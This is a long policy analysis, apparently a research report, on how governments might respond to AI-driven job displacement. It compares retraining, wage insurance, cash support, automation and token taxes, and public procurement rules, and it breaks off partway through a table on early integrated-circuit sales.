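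Two studies of the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program reached opposite conclusions. A 2012 Mathematica study compared participants with other unemployed workers over four years. By the end, participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time they spent in training. Mathematica estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

Some government investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did, so a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on which investigator handled the petition. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman used this variation and 20 years of Census data to estimate the effect of that help. He found that participants gave up about $10,000 while they trained and earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

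Hyman's method is more convincing because the choice of investigator has little to do with the worker, whereas people who enter such a programme may differ from other unemployed workers in ways a researcher can't see. Timing also explains part of the disagreement. Anyone who gives up a year or two of pay to retrain is likely to look worse off after four years than after ten, and Mathematica's participants were looking for work during the Great Recession. But Hyman also found that the gains faded. One explanation he suggested is that technology keeps changing which skills employers want, and AI could speed that up.

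Most of the people who needed Trade Adjustment Assistance never got it. Chinese competition eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Equitable Growth notes that between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Workers first had to prove that imports had cost them their jobs, and many waited months or years for help. Proving that AI had caused a particular layoff would be even harder, which is a good reason to open any new programme to everyone who loses a job.

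Training places are still scarce. In a US labour force of about 170 million, displacement in Levy Yeyati's model would peak at 4.5 million workers a year on the slow path and 14.9 million on the fast one. The main federal programme trains 37,119 people a year, or one for every 120 displaced workers on the slow path and one for every 400 on the fast one. Even if only one in ten displaced workers needed a place, the programme would have to grow twelvefold on the slow path or fortyfold on the fast one. Relative to the size of its economy, the United States spends less than a fifth of the advanced-country average on training and employment services.

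The programme may also have made job losses more likely. Equitable Growth argues that politicians used it as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. Unions called it "burial insurance." A government that announces generous support for workers displaced by AI could likewise find it easier to put off deciding how fast AI should be adopted.

### Wage insurance

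Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. In the American version, part of trade adjustment assistance, workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone whose annual wage fell from $48,000 to $40,000 would receive $4,000 a year. Payments start only once the worker has a new job, which gives them a reason to find one quickly.

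*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, in a sample of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the paper measures the same age gap among workers whose petitions the government had refused.

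Workers eligible for the subsidy were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four years. They earned over $18,000 more across the four years, a gain of about 26%. Almost all of the gain came from returning to work sooner, since they were no more likely than others to change industry or move. The government collected more in extra taxes and saved more in unemployment benefits, together, than it spent on the subsidy.

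Results from Canada and Germany were much weaker, but strict rules kept many people out of both schemes. A Canadian experiment in five cities offered 75% of the wage gap for two years, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few qualified, and the effects were modest. In the American study, over 40% of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany offered workers over 50 half of the gap in the first year and 30% in the second, but only if they applied before starting the new job. When researchers told more people about the scheme, the number using it barely rose, and the estimates of its effects were too imprecise to be informative.

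One strong study of people around the age of 50 is a narrow basis for a national programme, and Hyman and colleagues caution that their estimates apply to a small scheme. If vacancies are limited, a subsidised worker who finds a job sooner may be taking it from somebody else. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found signs of this in France in 2013, after varying the share of young job seekers who received placement help across 235 local labour markets. Those who got help found stable jobs faster, but part of their gain was a loss for those who didn't, particularly where jobs were scarce. Job-search help and wage insurance would therefore be least effective when many employers cut jobs together, which is the situation that most worries people about AI.

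### Unconditional cash

Cash support doesn't depend on vacancies or training places. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial, run by the research group OpenResearch, that gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people chosen at random. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Compared with the control group, people who got the larger payment had about $1,800 a year less income apart from the payments, and their participation in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. They were still much better off, because they kept about 84 cents of each extra dollar. They also reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference then vanished.

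Other trials suggest a different effect on work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots, but only four of those gave money to 500 people or more. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concluded from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, but the Project is an advocacy group, and its paper combined randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most of these because of its size and length.

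None of this is strong evidence of what a laid-off accountant would do with the money. And if AI left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, it would matter less that some recipients stopped looking for work.

The larger problem is cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. If 6% of the labour force lost their work, paying the same amount only to them would cost about $153 billion, but officials would have to decide who counted as displaced, as they did under trade adjustment assistance. Neither kind of payment changes employers' incentive to automate. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, adds that cash does little to restore the political leverage people have when the economy needs their labour, and that a government could later stop paying.

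### Transition insurance

Several recent proposals combine these programmes into what their supporters call transition or adjustment insurance. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) sets out a costed version. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would set a national minimum for unemployment benefits, extend them automatically when layoffs rise, and add federal wage insurance. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) would have unions run jobless benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions.

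In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, which make sense if the disruption is temporary. Everyone would also get a small payment funded by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could increase the payment if jobs became permanently scarce.

Solon and Gramm (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, object that such programmes have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The evaluations support their objection to standard federal training, but not to wage insurance or staff help with job search, both of which raised people's earnings.

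Congress usually acts late to help displaced workers, and automatic triggers would fix that. Much of the debate about Chinese imports took place only after the damage was entrenched. Dynan and colleagues suggest either starting a modern form of trade adjustment assistance on a small scale now, so the government could expand it quickly, or passing a law that would start it if unemployment stayed above a set level.

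### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026 and organised it by the unemployment rate. Unlike most plans for supporting workers, it states when support might stop being enough.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with workers changing jobs often | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, training grants, better job matching |
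| 2 | About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, aid for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support moving towards a common minimum, new taxes, more public spending on care and other work with people; basic income and public investment funds as possibilities to study |

Anthropic's framework warns that retraining, job matching and help with moving may fail to restore full employment if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy. Policymakers would then have to consider how fast firms roll out AI. If disruption reached the level described in Tier 2, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement, as long as they applied to every firm. It does not say what those measures would be, and the specific policies it lists under Tier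 2 all support workers after they lose their jobs. The retention credit in Tier 1 comes closest to a policy for managing the pace.

Anthropic sells AI and would lose revenue if customers adopted it more slowly. Its statement that support could fail goes against that interest, so there is some reason to believe it. There is more reason to doubt the choice of 10% as the threshold for intervention, since AI companies could sell freely until it was reached.

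That threshold also has a practical problem, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI permanently puts 6% of workers out of a job, but two-thirds of them leave the labour force. Unemployment that started at 5% would rise only to about 7% and never reach Tier 2. If a government tied pacing policies to unemployment alone, those policies might never take effect. Anthropic does recommend watching labour force participation, wages and other signals as well.

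### Could growth pay for much larger support?

One reply to these worries about cost is that AI would also make the country richer. If AI displaced people quickly because it was so productive, the government could tax the gains to pay for support on a scale it couldn't afford today.

Dynan and colleagues examined this by adding faster growth to the Congressional Budget Office's 30-year projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%. They assumed no new policies.

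| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers out of work | Who gets the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39% of GDP |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% of GDP |

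In the last scenario, GDP ends up 35% higher than it would have been. Giving $15,000 a year to each of the roughly ten million people out of work would cost about 3% of what the federal government now spends apart from defence and interest. Doubling the payment would still be affordable. In the long run, a rich enough economy could support even this many people if voters wanted it to.

The money for this support is hard to collect. Growth in the last scenario is twice as strong as in the second, but debt falls by the same amount because the government takes about 15% of the extra capital income, compared with 26% of the mix of wages and capital income in the second. If part of the gain came as wages instead, debt would fall by 94% of GDP. Without higher taxes on capital, the growth that displaces the most workers would also raise the least revenue, relative to its size, for supporting them.

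Some of the expected savings may also not materialize. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only two come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Retirees' benefits, for example, would fall behind workers' incomes. Congress has in the past kept much of its spending roughly in line with GDP, and if it did so again, less would be left for displaced workers.

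The job losses in these scenarios build up over a decade or more, but on Levy Yeyati's fast path, displacement peaks after about two years, when little of the extra revenue would have arrived. The government could borrow to cover the gap, though it already owes about a year's GDP.

### When support is enough

Supporting displaced workers without slowing AI is the right policy when they can find new jobs about as fast as AI displaces them and lose mainly income in the meantime. Slowing AI would then reduce output to prevent a loss that money could compensate for. Conditions in 2026 look closer to this than to a crisis, since few firms report that AI has cut their employment. It would also be hard to justify slowing the whole economy to help young workers in a few occupations when the government has barely tried to help them directly.

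Money can't make up for every loss, though. One study that Dynan and colleagues review found that long-serving male workers were much more likely to die in the year after losing their jobs, with some effect still visible two decades later. In an experiment in a refugee camp, paid work improved people's psychological well-being more than cash did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Larger payments to people who have stopped looking for work would leave much of this harm in place.

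The best sign that support has reached its limit would be people taking longer to find new work, and more of them leaving the labour force, even where benefits arrive on time and training places are open. More money would then do little to shorten the wait for work. If training places are full or benefits arrive late, the government should fix those problems first, unless jobs are disappearing faster than it can build the programmes.

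## Would a tax on automation slow it?

Wage insurance and cash payments help workers after an employer has replaced them. A tax on automation would make replacing them less profitable, so a large enough tax would slow automation. Economists disagree about when governments should want to slow it, and the taxes now before Congress are much smaller than the one recommended in the best-known recent model.

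### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Most economic arguments for gradual adoption rest on the harm to displaced workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms can also automate more than is good for them, because workers buy what firms sell. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a small part of the harm from that worker's lost spending, which is spread across every firm in the market.

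In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks, a, to hand to AI. Three quantities determine the choice:

- s is the saving on each automated task, or the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- d is the spending that the sector loses for each automated task. It equals the wage, times the share of lost income that nothing replaces, times the share of income that workers spend in the sector.
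- k measures friction. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI into the next task costs k × a.

Automating one more task therefore changes a firm's profit by

s − d/N − ka

The firm stops when this reaches zero, at a = (s − d/N)/k. If all the firms chose together, they would count the whole loss of spending and stop at a = (s − d)/k.

Suppose there are ten firms and AI costs 30% of the wage, so the saving s is 70% of the wage. Other income replaces 30% of what displaced workers lose, and workers spend half of their income in the sector. The lost spending d is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35% of the wage. Let k equal the wage. Each firm bears only a tenth of d, so it automates 0.70 − 0.035, or 66.5%, of its tasks. The joint optimum, which counts all of d, is 0.70 − 0.35, or 35%.

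Firms and workers both do worse when firms automate 66.5% of tasks than when they automate 35%. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit rises by 1.2% of its original wage bill instead of 6.1%, and workers' total income falls by almost half instead of a quarter. But no firm gains by holding back alone, because its best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Every member of an agreement to automate less would therefore have a reason to cheat. Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would choose 35% on its own, while two firms would automate 52.5%.

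The correcting tax charges each firm for the losses it causes its rivals, which are d × (1 − 1/N), or 31.5% of the wage for each automated task. This lowers the firm's chosen level of automation to 0.70 − 0.035 − 0.315 = 35%. The tax doesn't have to be exact, because the loss grows with the square of the excess automation, so a tax half the right size would still remove three-quarters of the loss.

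In this model, neither a basic income nor a tax on profits changes how much the firm automates. A basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not the firm automates, so s, d and k stay the same. If the government takes a fifth of profits, the amount of automation that gave the firm the largest profit before the tax still does so after it.

Money that goes only to displaced workers is different because it replaces some of the spending they would have cut. If wage insurance and new jobs replaced 60% of lost income instead of 30%, the joint optimum for automation would rise to 50% and the tax needed to reach it would fall to 18% of the wage, but firms would automate slightly more, at 68%.

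### Does the result survive more realistic assumptions?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several assumptions of their basic model, including fixed wages. If layoffs push wages down, people become cheaper relative to AI and firms automate less, but each firm still ignores most of the spending its layoffs eliminate. With wages 20% lower and all else equal, the ten firms would automate about 47% of their tasks, compared with the 22% that would be best for them as a group.

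The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, firms would automate 63.6% of tasks instead of 66.5%, and the joint optimum would stay at 35%. More productive AI widens the gap between what firms automate and the joint optimum, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others, but they can't all succeed.

A more serious weakness is that the model has only one sector. Few people spend half their income on what their own industry sells. An insurance clerk might spend 2% of hers on insurance. At 2%, the gap between what the ten firms choose and what would be best for them jointly shrinks from 31.5 percentage points to 1.3. If the clerk is laid off, the rest of the spending she cuts is lost to grocers, landlords and carmakers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a single sector understates the problem, since layoffs in one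 industry reduce sales in all the others. That is right if the money disappears from the economy. But the insurer's owners and customers have more to spend, some of it at the grocer's, and a one-sector model can't show how much of the loss they make up.

The model also measures gains and losses in money. Its firms produce the same quantity of goods whether people or AI do the work, and when customers have less to spend, the price falls until everything sells. Buyers therefore save exactly what the firms lose in revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar problem when AI raises output, because their measure then understates how much more people can consume. Displaced workers are still worse off, but it is less clear that society as a whole loses.

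The model also has no central bank. If layoffs reduced spending and prices across the economy, the Fed could cut interest rates without the conflict between jobs and inflation that Cook described. A tax would be most useful if rate cuts could not restore the lost demand.

Published commentary divides along similar lines. A 2025 column in The Korea Times, which appeared before the paper, rejected the idea that automation destroys demand. It argued that the savings return as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices, which create jobs elsewhere, and that productivity growth has never raised overall unemployment. This describes the long run well, but it doesn't rule out several bad years, which are enough for the model's result to hold. The blogger aiwithmike, in *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, points out that the externality would change sign if displaced workers quickly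 found better-paid jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree, and in that case would subsidise automation. They think it unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026), a longtime supporter of basic income, accepts the tax but disputes the paper's view of basic income. He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to the people they displace. The exemption for lower prices looks too generous, since competition would force many firms to cut prices anyway.

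If the model is right, profits in crowded industries should fall while those industries lay off large numbers of people. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so a fall would be hard to explain otherwise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement is not yet large enough for this pattern to appear. For now, the model gives a reason to expect some excess automation, but the 31.5% figure is only an illustration.

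### When to tax and when to subsidise

Bill Gates suggested a robot tax in 2017 to pay for retraining, and economists have since worked out when one might be justified. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in 2022 that the best robot tax is temporary. It protects people who trained for jobs that robots then took, and falls to zero as they retire and younger workers choose occupations with the robots in mind.

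Other models recommend a subsidy first and a tax later. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides workers into cognitive and manual, and AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual ones. While cognitive workers have the advantage, this narrows the gap and makes redistribution easier, so the government should subsidise AI. Once AI has pushed cognitive workers' pay so low that they start to consider manual jobs, the government should tax it. A basic income doesn't change either conclusion. The paper suggests that AI could reach this threshold soon. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), the economist Uwe Thuemmel also recommended subsidising industrial robots early on and taxing them later, once they are cheap and inequality has grown.

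These papers differ on when to tax AI because their proposals are meant to protect different people. A government worried about mid-career workers would tax AI early, while one worried about the gap between office and manual pay would wait.

### The tax code already favours machines

The United States currently taxes labour more heavily than software and equipment, which favours automation. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo compared the effective tax rates on labour and capital, counting the taxes that workers, firms and investors pay. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) summarises their results. The rate is 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment, down from about 20% on software and equipment in 2000.

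About half of that fall came from more generous depreciation rules. A firm that buys a machine normally deducts the cost from its taxable income over several years. Under 100% bonus depreciation, it deducts the full cost in the first year, which is worth more. Congress introduced the full deduction in 2017, let it shrink after 2023 and made it permanent in 2025.

In the economists' model, the best tax rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Adopting them would raise employment by 4% and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. If the current rates stayed in place, a 10.15% tax on automation would raise employment by 1.14% and labour's share by 1.93 points. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%, which would discourage what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, the kind that replaces people but barely lowers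 costs.

AI that costs 30% of a wage cuts the cost of a task by 70%, so it would easily pass that test. Removing the tax tilt toward automation would stop firms from replacing people mainly for tax reasons, but it would do little to slow AI that is far cheaper than a worker. The model compares long-run outcomes and doesn't estimate how quickly firms would reach them.

Depreciation rules matter less for firms that rent AI than for those that own the hardware. An insurer can deduct its AI subscription immediately, just as it deducts its clerks' wages, so the tax bias in its choice between them comes mainly from taxes on employing people. Bonus depreciation helps the company that buys the chips and servers, and benefits the insurer only through a lower subscription price. Cutting payroll taxes would therefore correct the insurer's bias more directly than changing depreciation rules. Acemoglu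 and colleagues also estimate that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost over $162,000 for each job created, while cutting labour taxes instead would have cost less than $46,000.

### What happened when South Korea cut its subsidy

South Korea provides the only good evidence on a tax change aimed at automation. Since 2002 its government has given firms a tax credit for part of what they spend on automated equipment. In 2018 it cut the credit from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept their 7%. The press called this the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy, which raises the price of a robot for the affected firms just as a tax would.

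A study in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026), written with four co-authors, compares Korean industries with Japanese ones before and after the cut. Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than if they had followed the Japanese pattern. Within Korea, installations fell most in industries where the cut affected the largest share of firms.

This is a very large response to a two-point change in price, though Braun cites research in which ending a depreciation allowance of similar value reduced investment by 17–20%. But Korea's new government also raised taxes on large companies and reduced their research credits at the same time. Installations had already started to fall in 2017, when it announced the cut. Firms that expect a smaller credit next year would normally hurry to buy, so the early fall suggests that something else was holding them back too. These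 other causes probably account for some of the 30%.

The effect on jobs was much weaker. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, concluded that affected firms took on more workers. In the 2026 version, the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Only firms with easy access to finance expanded their workforce, by about 4%, and their wage bills did not rise significantly, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. Firms short of money cut investment and did not add workers. Korea also raised its minimum wage from 53% to 63% of the median wage between 2017 and 2019 (Doh, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *The economic effects of a rapid increase in the minimum wage*), which may have discouraged hiring and hidden part of the effect on jobs.

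ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes robot taxes, treats the Korean result as a warning because firms installed fewer robots with no clear gain in jobs. But in the Korean study, sales and profits improved after the cut among firms with easy access to finance, which suggests that the credit had been paying for robots of little value.

The Korean case shows that firms can respond strongly to the price of automation, and that slower automation doesn't guarantee more hiring. It is less informative about AI, because an industrial robot costs tens of thousands of dollars before it does any work, while a firm can start using AI for a small monthly fee.

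### The token tax bill

A bill before Congress, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax AI directly. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it in August 2026. It would tax companies that develop large general-purpose AI models or sell access to them (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*, 2026). The companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they process or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes.) The rates would rise as unemployment increases above 5% (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in building, infrastructure and care.

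Casar wrote in The American Prospect that the tax is meant to slow job loss as well as fund new jobs. At its starting rates, it would hardly slow automation. In the ten-firm example, AI costs 30% of the wage, so a 3% tax passed on in full adds 0.9% of the wage to the cost of each automated task. Firms would automate 65.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10% token tax. In the example, a tax at that rate would reduce the share of tasks automated to 63.5%. Reducing it to 35% would require a tax of 105% of the price of the AI.

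Falling prices weaken such a tax further. Suppose the price of AI halves every year and adoption depends only on price. A 3% tax then delays adoption by about two weeks, and a 10% tax by about seven weeks. Even a 105% tax delays it by only about a year, because halving the price roughly cancels the tax. A tax tied to the replaced worker's wage doesn't weaken as AI gets cheaper. If the price of AI fell to 10% of the wage, the correcting tax in the example would still be 31.5% of the wage, more than three times the price of the AI.

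The bill's rising rates could partly make up for this, but unemployment is a poor trigger for them. It also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax would go up even if AI had not caused the layoffs. Like Anthropic's thresholds, it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The higher rate would also come late, because unemployment rises only after people have lost their jobs.

Most other proposals are designed to raise money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that governments have enacted, proposed or could adopt, and 25 of the 34 fall on data centres, chips, data, or AI companies and their products. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. This would give the public part of the profits but wouldn't change customers' reason to automate. Senator Mark Kelly would use taxes on technology companies to finance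 a workers' fund (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

Taxes have one political advantage over most other policies that could slow AI adoption. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that the Senate can pass them by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

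### What exactly to tax

The tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend requires the government to know how many tasks each firm has automated. They suggest it could work this out from payroll records and audits of what firms buy. But a payroll can shrink because sales are down, and a firm can automate without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. New firms are even harder to assess. A start-up that handles insurance claims with AI and five employees has replaced nobody, yet it may take enough business from older insurers to put hundreds of clerks out of work. A tax on replaced workers would fall on the older insurers and help the start-up grow faster.

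South Korea avoided this problem by listing the equipment that qualified for its credit. Industrial robots have a standard technical definition, and firms have to buy and install them. But AI often arrives as an update to software a firm already uses.

Tokens are easier to count, and AI companies already count them to bill large customers. But token counts are a poor measure of displacement. A nurse who uses AI to check a diagnosis may use as many tokens as a program that replaces a receptionist. A small token tax would also tend to stop the least profitable uses first. Replacing a receptionist would still be worthwhile because it saves most of a salary, but help that saves the nurse five minutes might not be.

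Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, proposes a partial solution in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. He would start with a low token tax, on the grounds that employers pay social security contributions for people but not for AI, and raise it gradually. Firms would earn a credit for training workers, claiming a third of it for each year the worker stayed employed, at that firm or another. If firms could use the credit only against the token tax, the tax would fall most heavily on firms that adopted AI without helping their staff adapt. The government would still not have to decide which uses of AI replace people.

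A tax can also push the work abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that a usage tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive, while giving the government the means to monitor how people use AI. Congress could address the first objection by taxing American customers' use of AI wherever the supplier is based. Rajan concedes that payments to foreign suppliers are harder to track, but thinks the government could track them.

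It would be harder to stop a firm from sending the whole task abroad. An American insurer could pay a contractor in another country to process its claims, and the contractor could use untaxed AI. The insurer would import a finished service and buy no tokens that could be taxed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a charge at the border, like those that some governments plan or apply to carbon-intensive imports. Customs officials can estimate the carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel from the mill's production method, but they would have little evidence of how much of the work on an insurance claim was done by AI.

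## Can government purchasing set the pace?

To tax automation, a government has to measure what happens inside private firms. Purchasing rules avoid this difficulty because the government knows what it buys. A president can also change the rules for federal agencies without a vote in Congress.

Government purchasing rules can affect AI adoption in three ways. First, they govern the state's own use, so an agency that may not buy a claims-processing system keeps its clerks. Second, they set terms that suppliers may extend to other customers, since one version of a product is often cheaper to make than two. In a 2014 study, Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found a similar spillover in California, where private developers made more use of a green building standard after their cities required it for municipal buildings. Third, public orders can support a young technology before private customers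 want it, and withholding those orders can slow its development.

### How large a customer is the state?

American governments employ about 23 million people, or roughly one in seven workers on a payroll, and fewer than 3 million of them are federal employees. If public employers replaced nobody with AI while everyone else followed Levy Yeyati's fast path, displacement would peak at 7.5% of the workforce a year instead of 8.75%, assuming public jobs are as exposed as private ones. The lower peak is still almost three times the capacity in his main case.

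The government's share of AI spending is harder to estimate, because much AI is sold as part of cloud and office software. Stanford's AI Index counted about $5 billion in American public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2023, and $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024 alone. Contracts and investment are different kinds of spending, and the contract figure leaves out classified work. Even so, the government's direct share is probably no more than a few per cent.

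Governments pay for much more work than their own employees perform. Federal contracts are worth about $750 billion a year, and the Labor Department has long estimated that the firms holding them employ about a fifth of American workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, add that public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Public money also covers 92% of school spending. Conditions on this money could affect far more jobs than rules about which software an agency buys.

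### Federal rules favour speed

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles to it. It also restricts "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before deploying it, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the memorandum's requirements. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would seriously impede critical operations. A system that replaced fifty filing clerks without influencing decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety would not count as high-impact.

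The companion memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), has applied to new purchases since about October 2025. Agencies must test products before buying them where practicable, favour American AI and avoid depending on a single supplier. Suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memo doesn't cover AI that contractors choose to use themselves, so its rules usually wouldn't apply if an agency hired a firm to process its forms and the firm used AI instead of people. Under the memo, however, agencies should consider requiring contractors to disclose such use.

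In December, OMB issued a third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality. The memo gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. Its early draft banned foreign AI components and gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system for any lawful government purpose. By June, GSA had softened the ban to a preference and pulled back from the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October. It lets the government suspend its use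 of a language model at any time but generally exempts AI that contractors use internally, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause became milder after two rounds of comments, including criticism from industry, which suggests that even a very large customer has limited power to dictate terms to AI companies.

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than in 2024, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. By September 2026, more than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring policy, were using language models (Jamison 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). It is unclear from these figures how much the April memos contributed, because the number of reported uses had already more than doubled in 2024, before the memos,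 and private firms were adopting AI at the same time.

### New York's ban on replacing public employees

To slow job displacement, New York has restricted how public employers use AI. Its Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act) became law in December 2024. The main employment provisions are in an amendment that the legislature passed in early 2025. Public employers may not use AI in a way that causes employees to lose their jobs or reduces their regular hours, wages or benefits. They also may not transfer employees' current duties to an AI system.

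The second rule goes well beyond a ban on layoffs. An office that loses a clerk to retirement can't simply give the clerk's work to software. The original act also barred employers from giving AI future work of the kind employees ordinarily do, but legislators repealed that part before it took effect.

The New York State Assembly had presented the original bill as protection for the public as well as workers, with testing and human oversight of the AI that agencies used. Legislators repealed the requirements for impact assessments and human review, partly restored them in December 2025, and repealed them again two months later. Meanwhile, they extended the job protections from state agencies to schools, public universities and local governments. Outside New York City, local governments and school districts employed about 452,000 full-time workers in 2022.

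The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, probably exaggerates when it argues that the law blocks almost any productivity gain from AI. The law covers only AI that could materially influence the public's safety, welfare or rights, and it excludes basic automation. A tool that summarises internal meetings may fall outside it. A caseworker who uses AI to check an application is arguably still doing the same job, though a court or labour board might disagree.

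There is no good evidence yet of the law's effect on jobs or AI use. The Manhattan Institute searched court and labour-board decisions and found no formal disputes under it, but such cases can take more than a year to become public. The law's possible drawback, lost time savings, is easier to see. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. Self-reports may exaggerate the saving, but if New York's public employers give up even part of it, taxpayers and people waiting for services will be worse off.

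The protections expire in July 2028, so unless legislators renew them, the law only delays displacement. The delay could help if private employers have finished their heaviest cuts by then, because public employees would compete with fewer people for new work. If private cuts are at their peak in 2028, the delay would increase that competition.

### What public money did for earlier technologies

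Integrated circuits, the chips that combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon, are the classic case of government demand for a young technology. The American military and space programmes wanted small, reliable electronics for missiles and spacecraft, and would pay prices that few private customers could justify. The economist John Tilton assembled these figures in 1971:

| Year | American sales | Average price | Government share |
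|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

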